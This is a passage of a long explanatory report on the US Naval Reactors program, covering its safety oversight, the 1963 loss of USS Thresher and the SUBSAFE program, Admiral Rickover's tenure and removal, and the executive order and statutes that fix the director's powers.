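According to Mueller and colleagues, the laboratories still handled workplace safety similarly in 2026. Line managers and workers were mainly responsible for it, and safety professionals assisted and oversaw them. These professionals' managers reported to the head of the site, although their report describes the safety professionals' oversight as independent of production.

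### Responsibility and blame

Rickover believed that responsibility had to rest on a particular person. That person kept his full portion if he shared it with others, and was still responsible if he delegated it. Rickover's test was whether, after a failure, "you can point your finger at the man who is responsible".

Under the concurrence procedure, the author of a letter and his section heads stay responsible for the safety of a change however many others agree to it, and reviewers are responsible for their own judgments. Otherwise, when eight people had signed a letter, each could easily blame the other seven. An engineer is also supposed to treat a decision as his for the rest of his career. If he approves the thinner wall at 30, he may still be working there when the valves begin to wear out. NASA thought the office's stability had made this kind of ownership real.

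The office has some practical ways of keeping people connected to their decisions. It encourages engineers to write "Why?" documents, which record the reasons for a technical choice, so that a successor who wants to change a valve can find out why it was made a certain thickness. It also expects the official responsible for a requirement to join the teams that audit it. The official then sees how a shipyard applies the requirement and may find that it is hard to follow.

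People who expect blame may hide their mistakes. After an incident, the office quickly gathers those involved to establish what happened, without trying to assign blame. For the most significant events, a separate meeting usually follows to work out the causes and longer-term remedies. Mueller and colleagues list workplace safety principles that the office adopted in December 2007. One is that only a small portion of errors are reckless. Managers should therefore look mainly for failures in the system.

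This is compatible with holding one person responsible, though the two ideas sound different. An engineer can be responsible for a decision about a valve without being punished for an honest mistake in it, although that distinction may do little to reassure a junior sailor who has just made the mistake.

### The staff who advise the director

A director who settles disputes needs good advisers and reliable information. NASA reported that headquarters had about 380 people, 300 of them engineers. At the September hearing, the office's deputy director also gave a total of 380 but said that only about half were technical staff, so the technical share is uncertain. Another 240 people worked in the field offices.

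At headquarters, 25 section heads reported directly to the director, with generally no more than two technical levels below them. Only a group head and a section head stood between the valve engineer and the director. Including the field offices and prime contractors, about 40 people reported to the director. This gave him many ways to hear about a problem, though most executives would consider it far too many people to have reporting to them.

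The director also chose these people himself. Three senior staff members interviewed each engineer who applied to headquarters, and then the director did. Recruits committed to five years, after which the office invited the best to stay. All recruits took a basic course on reactors and then spent six months at a school at Bettis, so that everyone had the same grounding in nuclear engineering. Even the head of public communications had technical training. At least two engineers interviewed each officer who wanted to operate reactors at sea, and the director then made the final decision.

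Kauffman told the hearing that the office tended to hire people straight out of college because it wanted to teach them to be skeptical from the start. In *Naval Reactors (NR)*, Krahn offered the office's personnel management as a potential model for the Department of Energy. He had been an engineer on the office's staff, so he knew the system well but was not a neutral judge of it.

### Letters, incidents and examinations

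The director also received a steady supply of letters. In 2003 the schedule was roughly as follows:

| Who reported | How often |
|---|---|
| Heads of field offices and their technical assistants | A letter every two weeks |
| Prime contractors' general managers | A report every two weeks |
| Many of the managers just below them | A letter every four weeks |
| Captains of ships in maintenance | A letter every month |
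| Captains of ships in operation | A letter every three months |

The heads of the field offices and prime contractors also spoke privately with the director at least every two weeks. Letter writers had to discuss their subject with the responsible people at headquarters, so the director was not the only one who knew. Kauffman described the result as a kind of race among employees to be first to tell others about a problem. A laboratory manager tempted to keep quiet about a cracked valve had to assume that the field office would write about it anyway.

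Ships and sites also had to file separate incident reports on departures from normal operation, including poor performance by people as well as equipment. The ship's captain or the head of the site wrote directly to the director about the most serious class of problem. Near misses typically got a formal management review, and headquarters joined some of these. Crews dealt with smaller faults themselves, but inspectors later checked how well they had done it.

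Naval Reactors believed that small faults, left alone, eventually combine into large ones. In a 1991 review, the General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, read over 1,700 of the 12,000 reports from the program's nine land-based prototypes. Most described insignificant events, such as blown fuses, loose wires and trainees' mistakes. A large number of trivial reports is a good sign, because people who report a blown fuse will probably report something worse. It doesn't prove that crews report serious events, though, because auditors can't count events that nobody wrote down, and crews have sometimes cheated and falsified records.

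The yearly examination of each ship's crew was a partial check on this. A board of four to seven people, including one or two officers who had commanded ships, spent two or three days aboard the ship. They gave the whole engineering department a written test, went through its records, interviewed some of the crew and watched them respond to simulated emergencies. The board reported to the ship's superiors and separately to Naval Reactors, so the captain did not control what headquarters heard. Operators also had to requalify every two years.

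The office inspected shipyards and training sites as well. Every two years, about 20 senior people from headquarters examined each one, and the director presented the findings. Each site had to assess itself first. If the inspectors found a problem the site had missed, they criticized the site both for the problem and for missing it, which gave managers a reason to admit faults early.

### Contracts without bonuses

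The prime contractors had cost-plus-fixed-fee contracts in 2003. The government repaid their costs and added a fee agreed in advance, with no incentive payments or bonuses. A laboratory therefore earned nothing extra by finishing the valve calculation early, or by deciding that the wear test was unnecessary. But it earned nothing extra by saving money either, so headquarters had to know enough about the work to question the cost. Fixed fees would be a poor bargain for a customer without that knowledge.

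Makers of key components typically had fixed-price contracts, which create the opposite incentive, to spend less, because the supplier keeps whatever it saves. Naval Reactors used inspectors from the Defense Department's contract management agency to watch critical work at these companies. It chose the inspectors individually, and they took their technical direction from Naval Reactors instead of their own headquarters.

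### Disputes end with one person

The most obvious weakness is that disputes end with the director. When a submarine program manager and the technical authority disagreed about equipment outside the reactor plant, they could take the dispute to NAVSEA's commander or to an assistant secretary of the Navy, depending on the program. NASA's account of the Naval Reactors procedure lists no one above the director. His superiors in the two departments could presumably intervene, but they would need advice on reactors, and most of the government's naval reactor experts work for him.

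There is a reasonable case for having a single director settle disputes. Someone has to choose the valve's thickness, and a committee that compromised might choose one that nobody thought was right. A single director can't later blame a committee for the decision. He also serves for eight years, long enough to see the consequences of some of his mistakes.

But the procedure depends heavily on the director's character. Frank Bowman, the director in 2003, said he was uncomfortable if he heard no differing opinions on an important decision. Rickover had told managers to encourage disagreement and to put important arguments in writing, because weak ones are easier to spot on paper. Yet Beach, who admired Rickover, also remembered him humiliating subordinates. A director could follow every step of the procedure and still discourage his staff from writing dissents.

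The way the office chooses its people may also make them think alike. They arrive young, attend the same school, and owe their jobs to the director or one of his predecessors. The office evidently recognized this risk. Starting in 1996, Knolls ran a three-hour seminar on the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, in which instructors stressed that managers must seek out minority opinions. More than 5,000 people in the program had taken it by 2003. Nobody outside the office seems to know how often its engineers write dissents or how often the director agrees with them, so we can't tell whether its people really argue or have mostly learned to agree.

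### Outside review

Outside review could compensate for some of this, but it is narrow. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which regulates civilian power reactors, and its Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards assess the design of each new class of naval reactor. NASA described these assessments as detailed and independent, but said they were the only external reviews of the plants' safety apart from occasional inquiries by the General Accounting Office. If Bettis changed the valve ten years after the design review, the change would probably never reach the Commission. State and federal regulators can audit environmental matters, except those the law assigns to Naval Reactors.

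The General Accounting Office (GAO), now the Government Accountability Office, made the broadest of these inquiries in the early 1990s. Its staff spent 14 months examining environmental, health and safety practices at the laboratories and prototype sites, with full access to people and records, and found no significant deficiencies. This is better evidence than Naval Reactors' description of itself, but it is more than thirty years old and does not cover the ships at sea. GAO's more recent work includes *Environmental Liabilities* (2026), a study of the cost of cleaning up Naval Reactors' sites. A partnership with the Energy Department's cleanup office is on track to cut that cost by billions of dollars.

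Other outsiders have praised the office without regulating it. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (2002), which oversees other Energy Department nuclear sites, told Naval Reactors that it had maintained "a model program". The Board's opinion was well informed, partly because some of its members and staff, including Krahn, had worked for Naval Reactors. It is hard to find people who understand naval reactors but did not learn about them from the office. Most of its technical requirements are also classified, so an outsider checking the decision about the valve probably couldn't read the standard the valve had to meet.

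## The loss of USS Thresher and the limits of reactor authority

Naval Reactors' procedure covers only the valves in a submarine's reactor plant, not the many others aboard. On April 10, 1963, the Navy lost USS Thresher and all 129 people aboard. Searchers found no radioactivity above normal background levels, and Naval Reactors still reports that it has never had a reactor accident. Thresher's reactor seems to have shut itself down as designed, which took away the submarine's best means of resurfacing.

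### The last dive

Thresher was the first of a new class of attack submarines. Its test depth, the deepest it could safely go, is still secret. Published estimates put it at 1,300 feet, nearly twice the 700 feet of earlier American designs, according to the U.S. Naval Institute. Portsmouth Naval Shipyard, which had built Thresher, had just spent nine months repairing and modifying it. On April 9 Lieutenant Commander John Harvey, its captain since January, took it out for sea trials with seventeen civilians from the shipyard and equipment makers aboard.

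The next morning a rescue ship, USS Skylark, waited on the surface and kept in touch by underwater telephone. The court of inquiry's findings, in the U.S. Navy's *Record of Proceedings of a Court of Inquiry* (1963), give this sequence:

- 7:47: Thresher's crew reported that they were starting the deep dive.
- 9:11: The pumps that moved cooling water through the reactor stopped.
- 9:13: The crew told Skylark they were "experiencing minor difficulties", had the bow pointing up and were trying to blow water out of the ballast tanks.
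- 9:16 and 9:17: Skylark received two garbled messages. Its crew thought they heard "test depth" and "nine hundred north".
- 9:18: Navy listening equipment recorded a burst of noise that could have been the hull collapsing.

Skylark could have done very little. Its rescue chamber worked down to 850 feet, and the water was about 8,500 feet deep. Its captain reported losing contact with Thresher but left out the submarine's message about difficulties, although his operations officer had suggested including it. Rear Admiral Lawson Ramage, who had been leading the search, learned of the message two days later, when he read Skylark's telephone log.

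### What the court thought had happened

The court, five officers under Vice Admiral Bernard Austin, concluded that seawater had probably entered the engine room through an opening two to five inches across, according to the U.S. Navy (1963). They could not say what had broken, but they listed a faulty pipe joint as the first possible cause. About 3,000 of Thresher's joints had to withstand the full pressure of the sea. The builders had sealed them by silver brazing, melting a silver alloy into the gap between two pipes. Dean Axene, Harvey's predecessor, had already called flooding near test depth the most dangerous condition on the ship, in an evaluation quoted by iNFOnews.

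At that depth even a small leak does a lot of damage. When the court had a stream of water released at test-depth pressure in a dry dock, the stream produced tremendous force, spray, fog and noise. The officers thought spray like this had short-circuited Thresher's electrical equipment, stopping the pumps and triggering an automatic reactor shutdown. The crew had also been slow to find leaks, needing 20 minutes to isolate a simulated one in a drill shortly before the trials.

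Without propulsion, the crew had to rely on compressed air to push water out of the ballast tanks and make the submarine lighter. The Navy had tested this system only for a few seconds at a time in shallow water. The court ordered a longer test on Thresher's sister ship Tinosa, still at the shipyard. Air cools as it expands through a narrow opening, and on Tinosa the moisture in it froze on small strainers that kept dirt out of the valves. The ice repeatedly blocked the flow and crushed the strainers, which had not been part of the original design.

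### What people still dispute

Austin's court warned that people might come to accept its conjectures as facts, and some of those conjectures are still in doubt. As late as 2020, the public could read only 19 of more than 1,700 pages of testimony, according to the U.S. Naval Institute (2020). A team of volunteer researchers sued for the rest and won. An index to the U.S. Navy's *Thresher Court of Inquiry* (2020) lists 18 releases up to March 2022, including more than 600 photographs of the wreckage.

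In a later article for the U.S. Naval Institute (2023), the volunteers explained why they doubt there was a major flood. Bruce Rule, an acoustics expert who had briefed the court, said the recording he analyzed lacked the strong sounds he would have expected from one. Skylark's crew heard air entering the ballast tanks and the hull collapsing, but not flooding. The volunteers think water from smaller leaks, which Thresher's crew failed to pump out, may have made the submarine about 20,000 pounds too heavy. Others can't check Rule's reading because his chart is missing and the Navy released a different one.

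A letter published by NavSource, also based on acoustic data, puts the electrical failure first. In this account, the power supply was unstable for two minutes and then failed at 9:11, which stopped the pumps and shut down the reactor. The Navy told The Independent that it stood by the court's conclusions. In both accounts, the reactor shut down and the crew could not empty the ballast tanks. But if the electrical failure came first, the emergency began with the power supply to the reactor's pumps, and better pipe joints might not have prevented it.

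### How protecting the reactor endangered the ship

Shutting down the reactor when the pumps stopped was a sensible way to protect the core. But at Thresher's depth, the engines were also the main protection against flooding, because a submarine that is too heavy can still drive itself upward if it moves fast enough.

The crew were running the pumps at high speed, which took more electricity than anything but the ship's steam-driven generators could supply. The steam came from the reactor. If the generators failed, the pumps would stop and the reactor would shut down. At low speed, the pumps could have run on the battery, and the reactor could have kept working.

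Officers had chosen the high speed in April 1961, at a meeting a few hours before Thresher's first sea trials. They wanted full power available at once in case the submarine had to rise quickly. Rickover was there and agreed. The extra speed turned out to help little, but no one advised submarine crews to use the low setting until the court recommended it.

The procedure after a reactor shutdown made things worse by requiring the crew to cut off steam to the engine room, which stopped the main engines. This was presumably meant to keep the engines from cooling the plant too fast. That is a reasonable precaution in port, but at 1,300 feet the crew needed the steam more than they needed to protect the plant.

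Rickover told the court that the heat left in a reactor just after a shutdown could make enough steam for a few minutes of propulsion, and that Thresher could have used it to reach the surface. He had already approved a procedure for using this heat on USS George Washington, the first American submarine to carry ballistic missiles. Thresher could dive much deeper than George Washington but did not have the procedure, and no released document explains why. After the sinking, the Navy extended the procedure to all its nuclear submarines.

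This was a serious failure inside Rickover's own field. His office had the necessary knowledge and had acted on it for one ship. Nobody knows how much water was aboard Thresher or how well its electrical system was working, so we can't tell whether a few minutes of steam would have saved it, but the crew had very few other options left.

### Rickover's testimony

Rickover began by speaking about the dead, saying that his group had chosen and trained many of them and that he felt the loss personally. He read a prepared statement. When the officers pressed him for more, he worried that casual remarks would look different in the official record, according to Bowdoin College's *Rickover's Testimony*.

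He harshly criticized how others had planned Thresher's dives, testifying that every aspect of the original 1961 plan had been unsafe because it did not allow for the greater depth. He'd had the planners change it so that the crew could go down more slowly and test equipment on the way. His criticism would be more convincing if he had not also agreed to run the pumps at high speed on the same trial.

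The people who planned the 1963 dive evidently did not have to follow Rickover's changes. Thresher's new captain and second-in-command scheduled a two-hour dive first and a more careful six-hour one afterward. Neither man had served on a deep-diving submarine, and no senior officer reviewed their plan. Rickover had been able to correct one dangerous dive because he was there, but dive plans were not his responsibility.

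Reactor authority had the same limit with pipe joints. In May 1961, a one-inch pipe on Thresher failed at a badly brazed joint. Rickover then required welded joints in every reactor system exposed to seawater, and he had the other saltwater pipes in the reactor plant built to the same standard as the rest of the plant. Elsewhere on the ship, the shipyard kept its brazed joints. A critic named Conway objected in Invention & Technology's *What Sank The Thresher?* that nobody could protect a submarine by dividing it into compartments this way. The written specifications for the two parts of the ship were fairly similar, which means much of the difference lay in how strictly people enforced them.

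Rickover's authority also affected parts of the ship he did not control, because he had to approve the officers. Vice Admiral William Smedberg, the Navy's head of personnel, told the court that Rickover was legally responsible for reactor safety and entitled to set his own standards. But Smedberg had wanted to train about 117 experienced officers from conventional submarines over three years. Rickover disagreed, and the Secretary of the Navy settled on 19. Ramage complained that the engineers coming up through the nuclear program knew too little about weapons, sonar and submarine operations to be second-in-command.

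It's hard to say how much this contributed to the loss. Smedberg considered Harvey one of the best-qualified officers available. The Navy had moved Harvey's predecessor because it was launching missile submarines faster than it could train captains for them. It would have needed many more officers even if Rickover had been easier to please.

Rickover had more influence after the disaster. He was the main witness on July 23, 1963, his first appearance on the subject according to the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy's *The Loss of the USS Thresher Congress Testimony* (1965). He used the hearings to promote his own system of management, according to Callaghan's *Effects of the USS Thresher Disaster upon Submarine Safety and Deep-Submergence Capabilities* (1987). He had a good case because his welded pipes were better than the shipyard's brazed ones. But the members of Congress were also his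 oldest allies, and the steam procedure deserved at least as much of their attention.

### Joints that nobody had to test

The shipyard had plenty of warning about its joints. In November 1960, a five-inch joint failed on USS Barbel at a depth of about 650 feet. On USS Skipjack, ultrasonic tests found that about 22.5 percent of the joints fell below the required standard, and the shipyard did not report the results to the Bureau of Ships.

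In August 1962 the bureau ordered the shipyard to test Thresher's old joints with ultrasound too. Workers had to strip the insulation from the pipes first, which took time, and the shipyard had permission to test only as many joints as it could without delaying the ship. It stopped after 145 joints, about 14 percent of which were substandard. Sullivan estimated that, at the same rate, the ship could have had more than 400 bad joints.

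Many senior officers thought this was acceptable. Thresher had been to test depth more than 40 times, and they believed any joint still holding must be sound. Their argument was weak, because joints that had passed pressure tests had already failed on other submarines.

The court found that the shipyard sometimes treated specifications as goals instead of requirements, and that no organization at any level of the Navy had sole responsibility for submarine safety. The shipyard, the bureau and the submarine force all knew about the problem with the joints, and the court criticized all three for not pursuing it hard enough. Each could reasonably assume that the others would object if the joints were dangerous.

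### How SUBSAFE works

The Navy created SUBSAFE in June 1963, less than two months after the sinking, and issued its certification rules that December. The basic structure was still in place when Sullivan described it in 2003.

Engineers set SUBSAFE's boundary by identifying every structure, system and component that keeps the sea out or lets the submarine recover if water gets in, and marking these on diagrams. Thresher's brazed joints and ballast air system would have been inside the boundary. Other programs cover fire, weapons and reactor safety. Sullivan thought it important to keep SUBSAFE this narrow so that its staff did not spread their attention too thinly.

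The Navy certifies the design, material, workmanship and testing of everything inside the boundary. For a pipe joint, the drawing must meet the requirements, the shipyard must be able to show that it bought and installed the right metal, and the workers must sign for the joint and its tests. The Navy keeps these records, called objective quality evidence, for the life of the submarine. Thresher's pressure-test records were so poor that the court had trouble working out which joints the shipyard had tested.

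The shipyard could send Thresher to sea with thousands of joints unexamined because nobody had to accept responsibility in writing for leaving them unchecked. SUBSAFE would require a warrant holder to do so. The official who certifies the submarine for sea trials must also check that everyone has agreed and discuss any dissent. A second review follows the trials, before the Navy lets the crew operate without restrictions.

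Repairs could undo all this, so SUBSAFE also controls work on systems the Navy has already certified. A month before Thresher sank, someone overpressurized one of its water tanks, which moved the tank an inch or two. The shipyard repaired and tested the tank but did not retest the nearby seawater system. Later calculations suggested that the stress on the pipes attached to the tank had not been excessive, so the incident probably did not cause the loss. Under SUBSAFE, the people who authorize, perform and test such a repair must sign for it, and the affected systems must return to a fully certified condition. Crews and shipyards also inspect critical parts at fixed intervals, because sound joints can corrode.

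The auditors inspect a sample of each submarine's equipment as well as its records. When they audit a shipyard or an engineering office, they also watch people work. Watching might have revealed that a shipyard was treating specifications as goals before it had built a whole submarine that way.

The Navy had audited shipyards since 1963, but it did not set up an independent audit office, the Submarine Safety and Quality Assurance Office, until September 1985. The year before, it had ordered a review of the whole SUBSAFE program. Senior reviewers found complacency, which they blamed on past success, and people had begun to treat standards as goals, as they had in 1963. Investigators of the Columbia accident later recommended SUBSAFE to NASA as one model, according to SpaceNews.

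Separating the two offices makes this kind of drift easier to notice. Engineers who own a requirement can relax it for a good reason, but if they also judged whether shipyards complied, they could stop enforcing it without ever deciding to. Separate auditors have to report any noncompliance, and the engineers must then enforce the requirement or openly approve an exception.

The Navy also tries to keep the memory of Thresher alive. In yearly training, NAVSEA's staff listen to a two-minute recording of a submarine's hull collapsing, and the instructors remind them that people were dying as it happened.

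### Losses before and after

Sullivan reported that the Navy lost 16 submarines to non-combat causes between 1915 and 1963, or about one every three years. At that rate it would have lost about 13 more by 2003. It lost one, USS Scorpion, which sank in May 1968 with 99 men aboard. The Navy had not certified Scorpion under SUBSAFE, and as of 2003 it had never lost a submarine it had certified.

This is strong evidence that something improved, but SUBSAFE probably does not account for all of the improvement. The earlier average includes primitive submarines from the First World War era, and the Navy's designs, training and rescue methods would have improved without it. The complacency discovered in the 1980s also shows that the Navy could go years without a loss while the program was weakening.

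Scorpion had not been certified, so its loss is not evidence that certification failed, and it is fair to leave it out of the count of certified submarines. But the loss does show that the program protected only the ships it had reached, and five years after Thresher it had not reached all of them. Sullivan added that SUBSAFE would not have prevented Scorpion's loss, which is harder to judge because people still disagree about the cause.

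### Who looks after the edge

Rickover's authority worked well for the pipes it covered. Joints in the submarine's other pipes held back the same seawater, but they depended on a shipyard that was in a hurry. The Navy chose to give the flooding risk outside the reactor plant its own requirements, engineers and auditors. It could have put Rickover in charge of the whole submarine, but his engineers were experts in reactors, and the rest of the ship already had its own designers.

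SUBSAFE dealt with the joints better than with the loss of steam. It covers a submarine's ability to recover from flooding, and propulsion is often the quickest way to recover, but Naval Reactors controls the rules for operating the reactor. A SUBSAFE auditor in 1963 could have found every untested joint on Thresher and still had no authority to question the instruction that cut off its steam. To see the danger in that instruction, someone had to know both how much heat remained in the reactor and how fast a flooded submarine sinks. The computer studies of how Thresher might recover from flooding at 1,300 feet were not finished until after it was lost.

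## Rickover's removal and the law that fixed his successors' powers

After the loss of Thresher, Rickover's formal authority still covered only the reactor plant. But the plant takes up much of a submarine, and its size and weight largely determine the size of the hull and the cost of the ship. Rickover could therefore influence the design of the rest of the ship as well.

### The Los Angeles class

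In the late 1960s the Navy was choosing its next attack submarine. Rickover wanted a fast one, with a much more powerful reactor adapted from a plant for surface ships. Navy designers were studying alternatives, and senior Pentagon officials doubted that the extra speed was worth the price. Rickover appealed to his allies in Congress and got his submarine, which became the Los Angeles class. The larger plant needed a larger hull, and the designers gave up some diving depth to save weight. Published estimates put the test depth at about 950 feet, compared with 1,300 for Thresher.

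By 1982 each of these submarines cost more than $600 million, and even President Reagan's enlarged military budget paid for only two or three a year, according to The New York Review of Books. The Soviet Union had about three times as many attack submarines and was building them faster. Some in the Navy wanted smaller nuclear submarines. Others wanted to bring back diesel-electric ones, because the same money would have bought three or four times as many. Rickover was apparently thinking of these plans when he asked Congress, "What is the difference whether we have 100 nuclear submarines or 200?"

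When Rickover died in 1986, a critic went further in the Los Angeles Times' *Once a Visionary, He Later Took On Reactionary Role*, arguing that Rickover had come to oppose innovation and that American submarines were more conservative than safety required. Soviet submarines had become faster, deeper-diving and more heavily armed.

The critic also conceded that American submarines were still ahead in quietness and sonar. That is a large concession, because quietness and sonar largely determine which of two submarines hears the other first. Rickover also had a serious case for speed, because in January 1968 a Soviet submarine had kept up with the carrier Enterprise at a speed that surprised American intelligence.

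Even if Rickover was right about speed, it is troubling that he won through his support in Congress. He was responsible for only one part of the submarine, and someone had to weigh speed against depth, cost and the number of submarines with the whole ship in mind. The Navy had handled this better with its first missile submarines, when Vice Admiral William Raborn ran the program and Rickover supplied the reactors. The New York Review's critic judged Raborn at least as brilliant a manager as Rickover had been with Nautilus.

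### Officers and successors

Rickover had power over people's careers because he chose officers for the nuclear program and could complain to Congress about superiors who got in his way. The critic in the Los Angeles Times accused him of ruining promising careers. Officers who had been aboard said his abrupt orders had endangered at least two submarines during sea trials.

Rickover's interviews with young officers were notorious. The biography by Polmar and Allen describes him bullying and cursing candidates, and rejecting one as soon as he learned that the man's father was an old enemy. Some candidates told the Navy's personnel chief afterward that they no longer wanted to stay in a Navy with such an admiral. Others had milder interviews. In *Recollections of Encounters with Admiral Rickover*, Sheehan describes standing at attention through a short interview in the winter of 1962–63, while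 Rickover asked whether he would finish the year among the top 100 in his class. Three of Rickover's staff had already interviewed Sheehan, so it is unclear how much Rickover's own interview added to the selection.

By 1980 the nuclear fleet was so short of officers that the Navy began assigning Naval Academy graduates to it whether or not they had volunteered. Rickover's manner was surely not the only reason, but driving officers away is a serious problem for a program that depends on excellent operators.

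Rickover's defenders can point out that he was trying to replace favoritism with merit. He thought the Navy promoted agreeable men from the right families. In his own organization, a junior officer who understood the work could give orders to a senior one who didn't. One officer told Polmar and Allen that Rickover had "infused the Navy with the idea of excellence". Even the critic in the Los Angeles Times agreed that his standards had produced many outstanding officers.

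Rickover's best argument for staying so long was that it kept him responsible. The Navy usually moved officers every two years or so, and he told Congress that this let them blame their predecessors when something went wrong. He said he could never do that because he had been there all along. But he didn't always accept responsibility. On the evening Thresher sank, according to Polmar and Allen, he telephoned the chief of the Bureau of Ships to say that he had been responsible only for the propulsion system and therefore could not be blamed. Yet as the rule for cutting off steam showed, decisions about the propulsion system affected the safety of the whole submarine.

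Polmar and Allen shared Beach's view that Rickover had blocked possible successors, which protected his position at the organization's expense.

### The gifts from General Dynamics

After Rickover left, a board of three senior Navy officials found that General Dynamics had given him $67,628 in gifts between 1961 and 1977 (Los Angeles Times, 1985). The company owned Electric Boat, the shipyard that built most of the nuclear submarines. Time's *Fresh Fish for Rickover* put the gifts' total value at $68,703 and noted that he had demanded some of them. The gifts included diamond earrings and a jade pendant worth $1,125 together, and $1,871 to clean his suits. The company once bought two water buffalo horns to satisfy his request for fruit knives, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knives Made from Buffalo Horns Went to Rickover* (1985).

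In May 1985, Navy Secretary John Lehman censured Rickover by letter and fined General Dynamics ten times the value of the gifts it had given him. Lehman called the gifts "trinkets" but also "clearly unethical and possibly illegal". A Los Angeles Times editorial (1985) complained that he was letting General Dynamics off lightly for much more expensive misconduct, including questionable bills to the Defense Department.

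The gifts came to about $4,000 a year and probably didn't buy much influence. Rickover spent his last years in office publicly accusing defense contractors of overcharging the government. Lehman was also hardly a neutral judge, since he had helped push Rickover out. Still, it is hard for a shipyard to deny gifts to an official who can stop its work. Rickover demanded very high standards of everyone else, and for years nobody seems to have been able to hold him to them.

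### The decision of 1981

Reagan decided in November 1981 to replace Rickover, who was 81, according to The Press' *Admiral retired* (1981). A critic in the Los Angeles Times attributed the decision to Rickover's feuds with contractors, his interference in other Navy programs and his arbitrary treatment of officers. The gifts Rickover had accepted can't have been a reason, since the Navy did not create the board to investigate them until 1984.

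Earlier presidents, under pressure from Congress, had kept extending Rickover's service past the retirement age. Reagan let the extension lapse, so he did not need to dismiss Rickover. The two met in the Oval Office on January 8, 1982, with Lehman and the Secretary of Defense, Caspar Weinberger, according to a photographic record at the Reagan Library (1982). Rickover's service ended on January 31. Only three members of Congress attended his last testimony, in which he said he would gladly sink all his ships for the sake of mutual disarmament.

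Admiral Kinnaird McKee took over the next day. He had commanded the Third Fleet and then directed naval warfare on the Navy staff. The Naval Historical Foundation's *ADM McKee Oral History Subjects Covered* (2014) lists the roles of Lehman, Weinberger and Admiral James Watkins in the handover. Their involvement suggests that the Navy's civilian leaders took a close interest in it.

Rickover had predicted disasters if he left. By 1986, four years after his departure, none had happened, and the Navy had kept his training and standards. This is good evidence that the office no longer needed him personally, though four years is short compared with a reactor's lifetime.

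### What Reagan ordered

On February 1, 1982, the day McKee started, Reagan signed Executive Order 12344. Its stated purpose was to preserve the program's "basic structure, policies, and practices" (Reagan Library, 1982). The order put in writing an arrangement that Rickover had built up gradually since the 1940s.

In the first two sections of his executive order, Reagan required the same person to head the program's offices in the Navy and the Department of Energy, so neither department can appoint its own reactor chief and split the program. The director must have a technical background and experience in naval nuclear propulsion, which rules out a general manager from outside the field. Reagan did not specify how much experience. He allowed civilians as well as officers, but every director so far has been an admiral.

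Under Section 3, both secretaries need the president's approval to appoint a director, who serves an eight-year term. Section 4 requires the president to nominate an officer who becomes director for the rank of admiral. The rank matters because the director heads a directorate within NAVSEA, and an admiral usually outranks NAVSEA's commander, who tends to be a vice admiral. The Senate must also confirm the promotion to full admiral, although Reagan's order does not mention this.

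Sections 5, 7 and 8 give the director his responsibility for the whole life of a plant, from research and design to "ultimate disposition". Three of the powers are especially important:

- The director prescribes and enforces the standards for reactor safety and radiation.
- He is responsible for operating procedures as well as equipment. The instruction that cut off Thresher's steam would clearly fall to him.
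- His agreement is necessary when the Navy selects and assigns the people who supervise, operate or maintain the plants. He can therefore keep an unsuitable officer away from a reactor, but he does not control the rest of that officer's career.

In the Department of Energy, the director supervises the Bettis and Knolls laboratories directly. In the Navy, he supervises "all technical aspects" of nuclear propulsion, while other officers command the ships and run the shipyards.

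Sections 6 and 9 cover the director's superiors. In the Navy he reports to the Chief of Naval Operations, its senior officer. In the Department of Energy he originally reported through an assistant secretary. He also has direct access to the Secretary of the Navy and the Secretary of Energy. If an assistant secretary wanted to cancel a test of reactor valves to save money, the director could appeal directly to the Secretary of Energy. But the secretary could still refuse him, and Reagan did not guarantee the office any budget.

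The order fixed the problem of succession much better than the other problems of Rickover's rule. The main difference is that a director now has to leave eventually, and his superiors have to find a qualified replacement. He can still be rude to young officers, demand a reactor that makes the whole submarine bigger, and lobby Congress for it.

### Who can dismiss the director

A single clause in Section 3 lets the Secretary of Energy and the Secretary of the Navy end or extend the director's term "with mutual concurrence", meaning that both must agree.

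Suppose a director refuses to let a carrier sail because of cracks in its reactor piping, and the Secretary of the Navy, who needs the ship, wants a more accommodating director. The Secretary can't end the director's term without the agreement of the Secretary of Energy, who isn't responsible for deploying carriers and would share the blame for an accident. Likewise, the Secretary of Energy would need the Navy Secretary's agreement to remove a director for spending too much at the laboratories.

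This protects the director well against one angry superior, but much less if both secretaries want him gone. They don't have to show that he has done anything wrong, and Reagan did not provide for a hearing or require them to notify Congress.

Both secretaries also serve the same president, who can tell them to agree and replace either one who refuses. The rule would probably not have saved Rickover, because Lehman wanted him out and Reagan was willing to remove him. But it would have required a second department to take part, and Congress could have questioned both secretaries about their reasons. That might deter a president who cared only mildly about removing a director.

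A president can also get around the rule by offering the director a better job, and the secretaries can do so by leaving him in place but severely underfunding his office. An eight-year term gives the director time to resist, but it doesn't oblige anyone to take his advice.

### From executive order to statute

In 1982 the whole arrangement still depended on the president. Reagan or any successor could have revoked the order by signing another one.

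Congress closed that gap on October 19, 1984, with one sentence in a defense authorization act. In the wording of the U.S. Code, the provisions of the order "shall remain in force until changed by law". A president would now need an act of Congress to set a three-year term or to let the Secretary of the Navy alone dismiss the director. This gave the office a government anchor, meaning legal backing that the supervised organization cannot withdraw on its own, so neither the Navy nor the Department of Energy can abolish the director's powers.

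Congress can change the order's terms, and in 1999 it did so slightly. It created the National Nuclear Security Administration inside the Department of Energy and made the director one of its deputy administrators, so he now reports to the Secretary of Energy through the head of that agency. Congress kept his direct access to the secretary and repeated that the rest of the order stays in force until changed by law (OpenJurist, *50 USC 2406*).

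Congress has moved the 1984 sentence twice. In 2003 it renumbered the sentence as part of the Atomic Energy Defense Act, which collected the permanent laws on the government's nuclear weapons and related programs. The sentence was then in Title 50 of the U.S. Code, which covers national defense. On December 18, 2025, Public Law 119-60 repealed the Title 50 version and restated it as section 6102 of Title 10, which covers the armed forces.

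Counsel Stack's *Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program*, a private reprint of the Code, gives the new section the same wording as the old one. The government's record of the act, GovInfo's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025), lists both sections among its references. This confirms that the act dealt with both, but the list does not include their wording, so this report relies on the reprint for the exact text.

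The U.S. Congress' *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025) keeps existing orders made under the authority of the Secretary of Energy or the head of the National Nuclear Security Administration in force until the president, the Secretary or another authorized official changes them "in accordance with law". This clause does not restore the president's power to revoke Reagan's order, because Reagan issued it under his own authority as president. Section 6102 protects that order separately.

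According to PolicyRisk, the 1999 provision remains in Title 50, and its notes now refer to section 6102. The order therefore has protection in two places, but Congress could still change the director's powers in a few lines of the yearly defense bill.

### Eight years in practice

Directors can be dismissed before their eight-year term ends, and some have left early, so the term is not the guaranteed minimum that people often describe.

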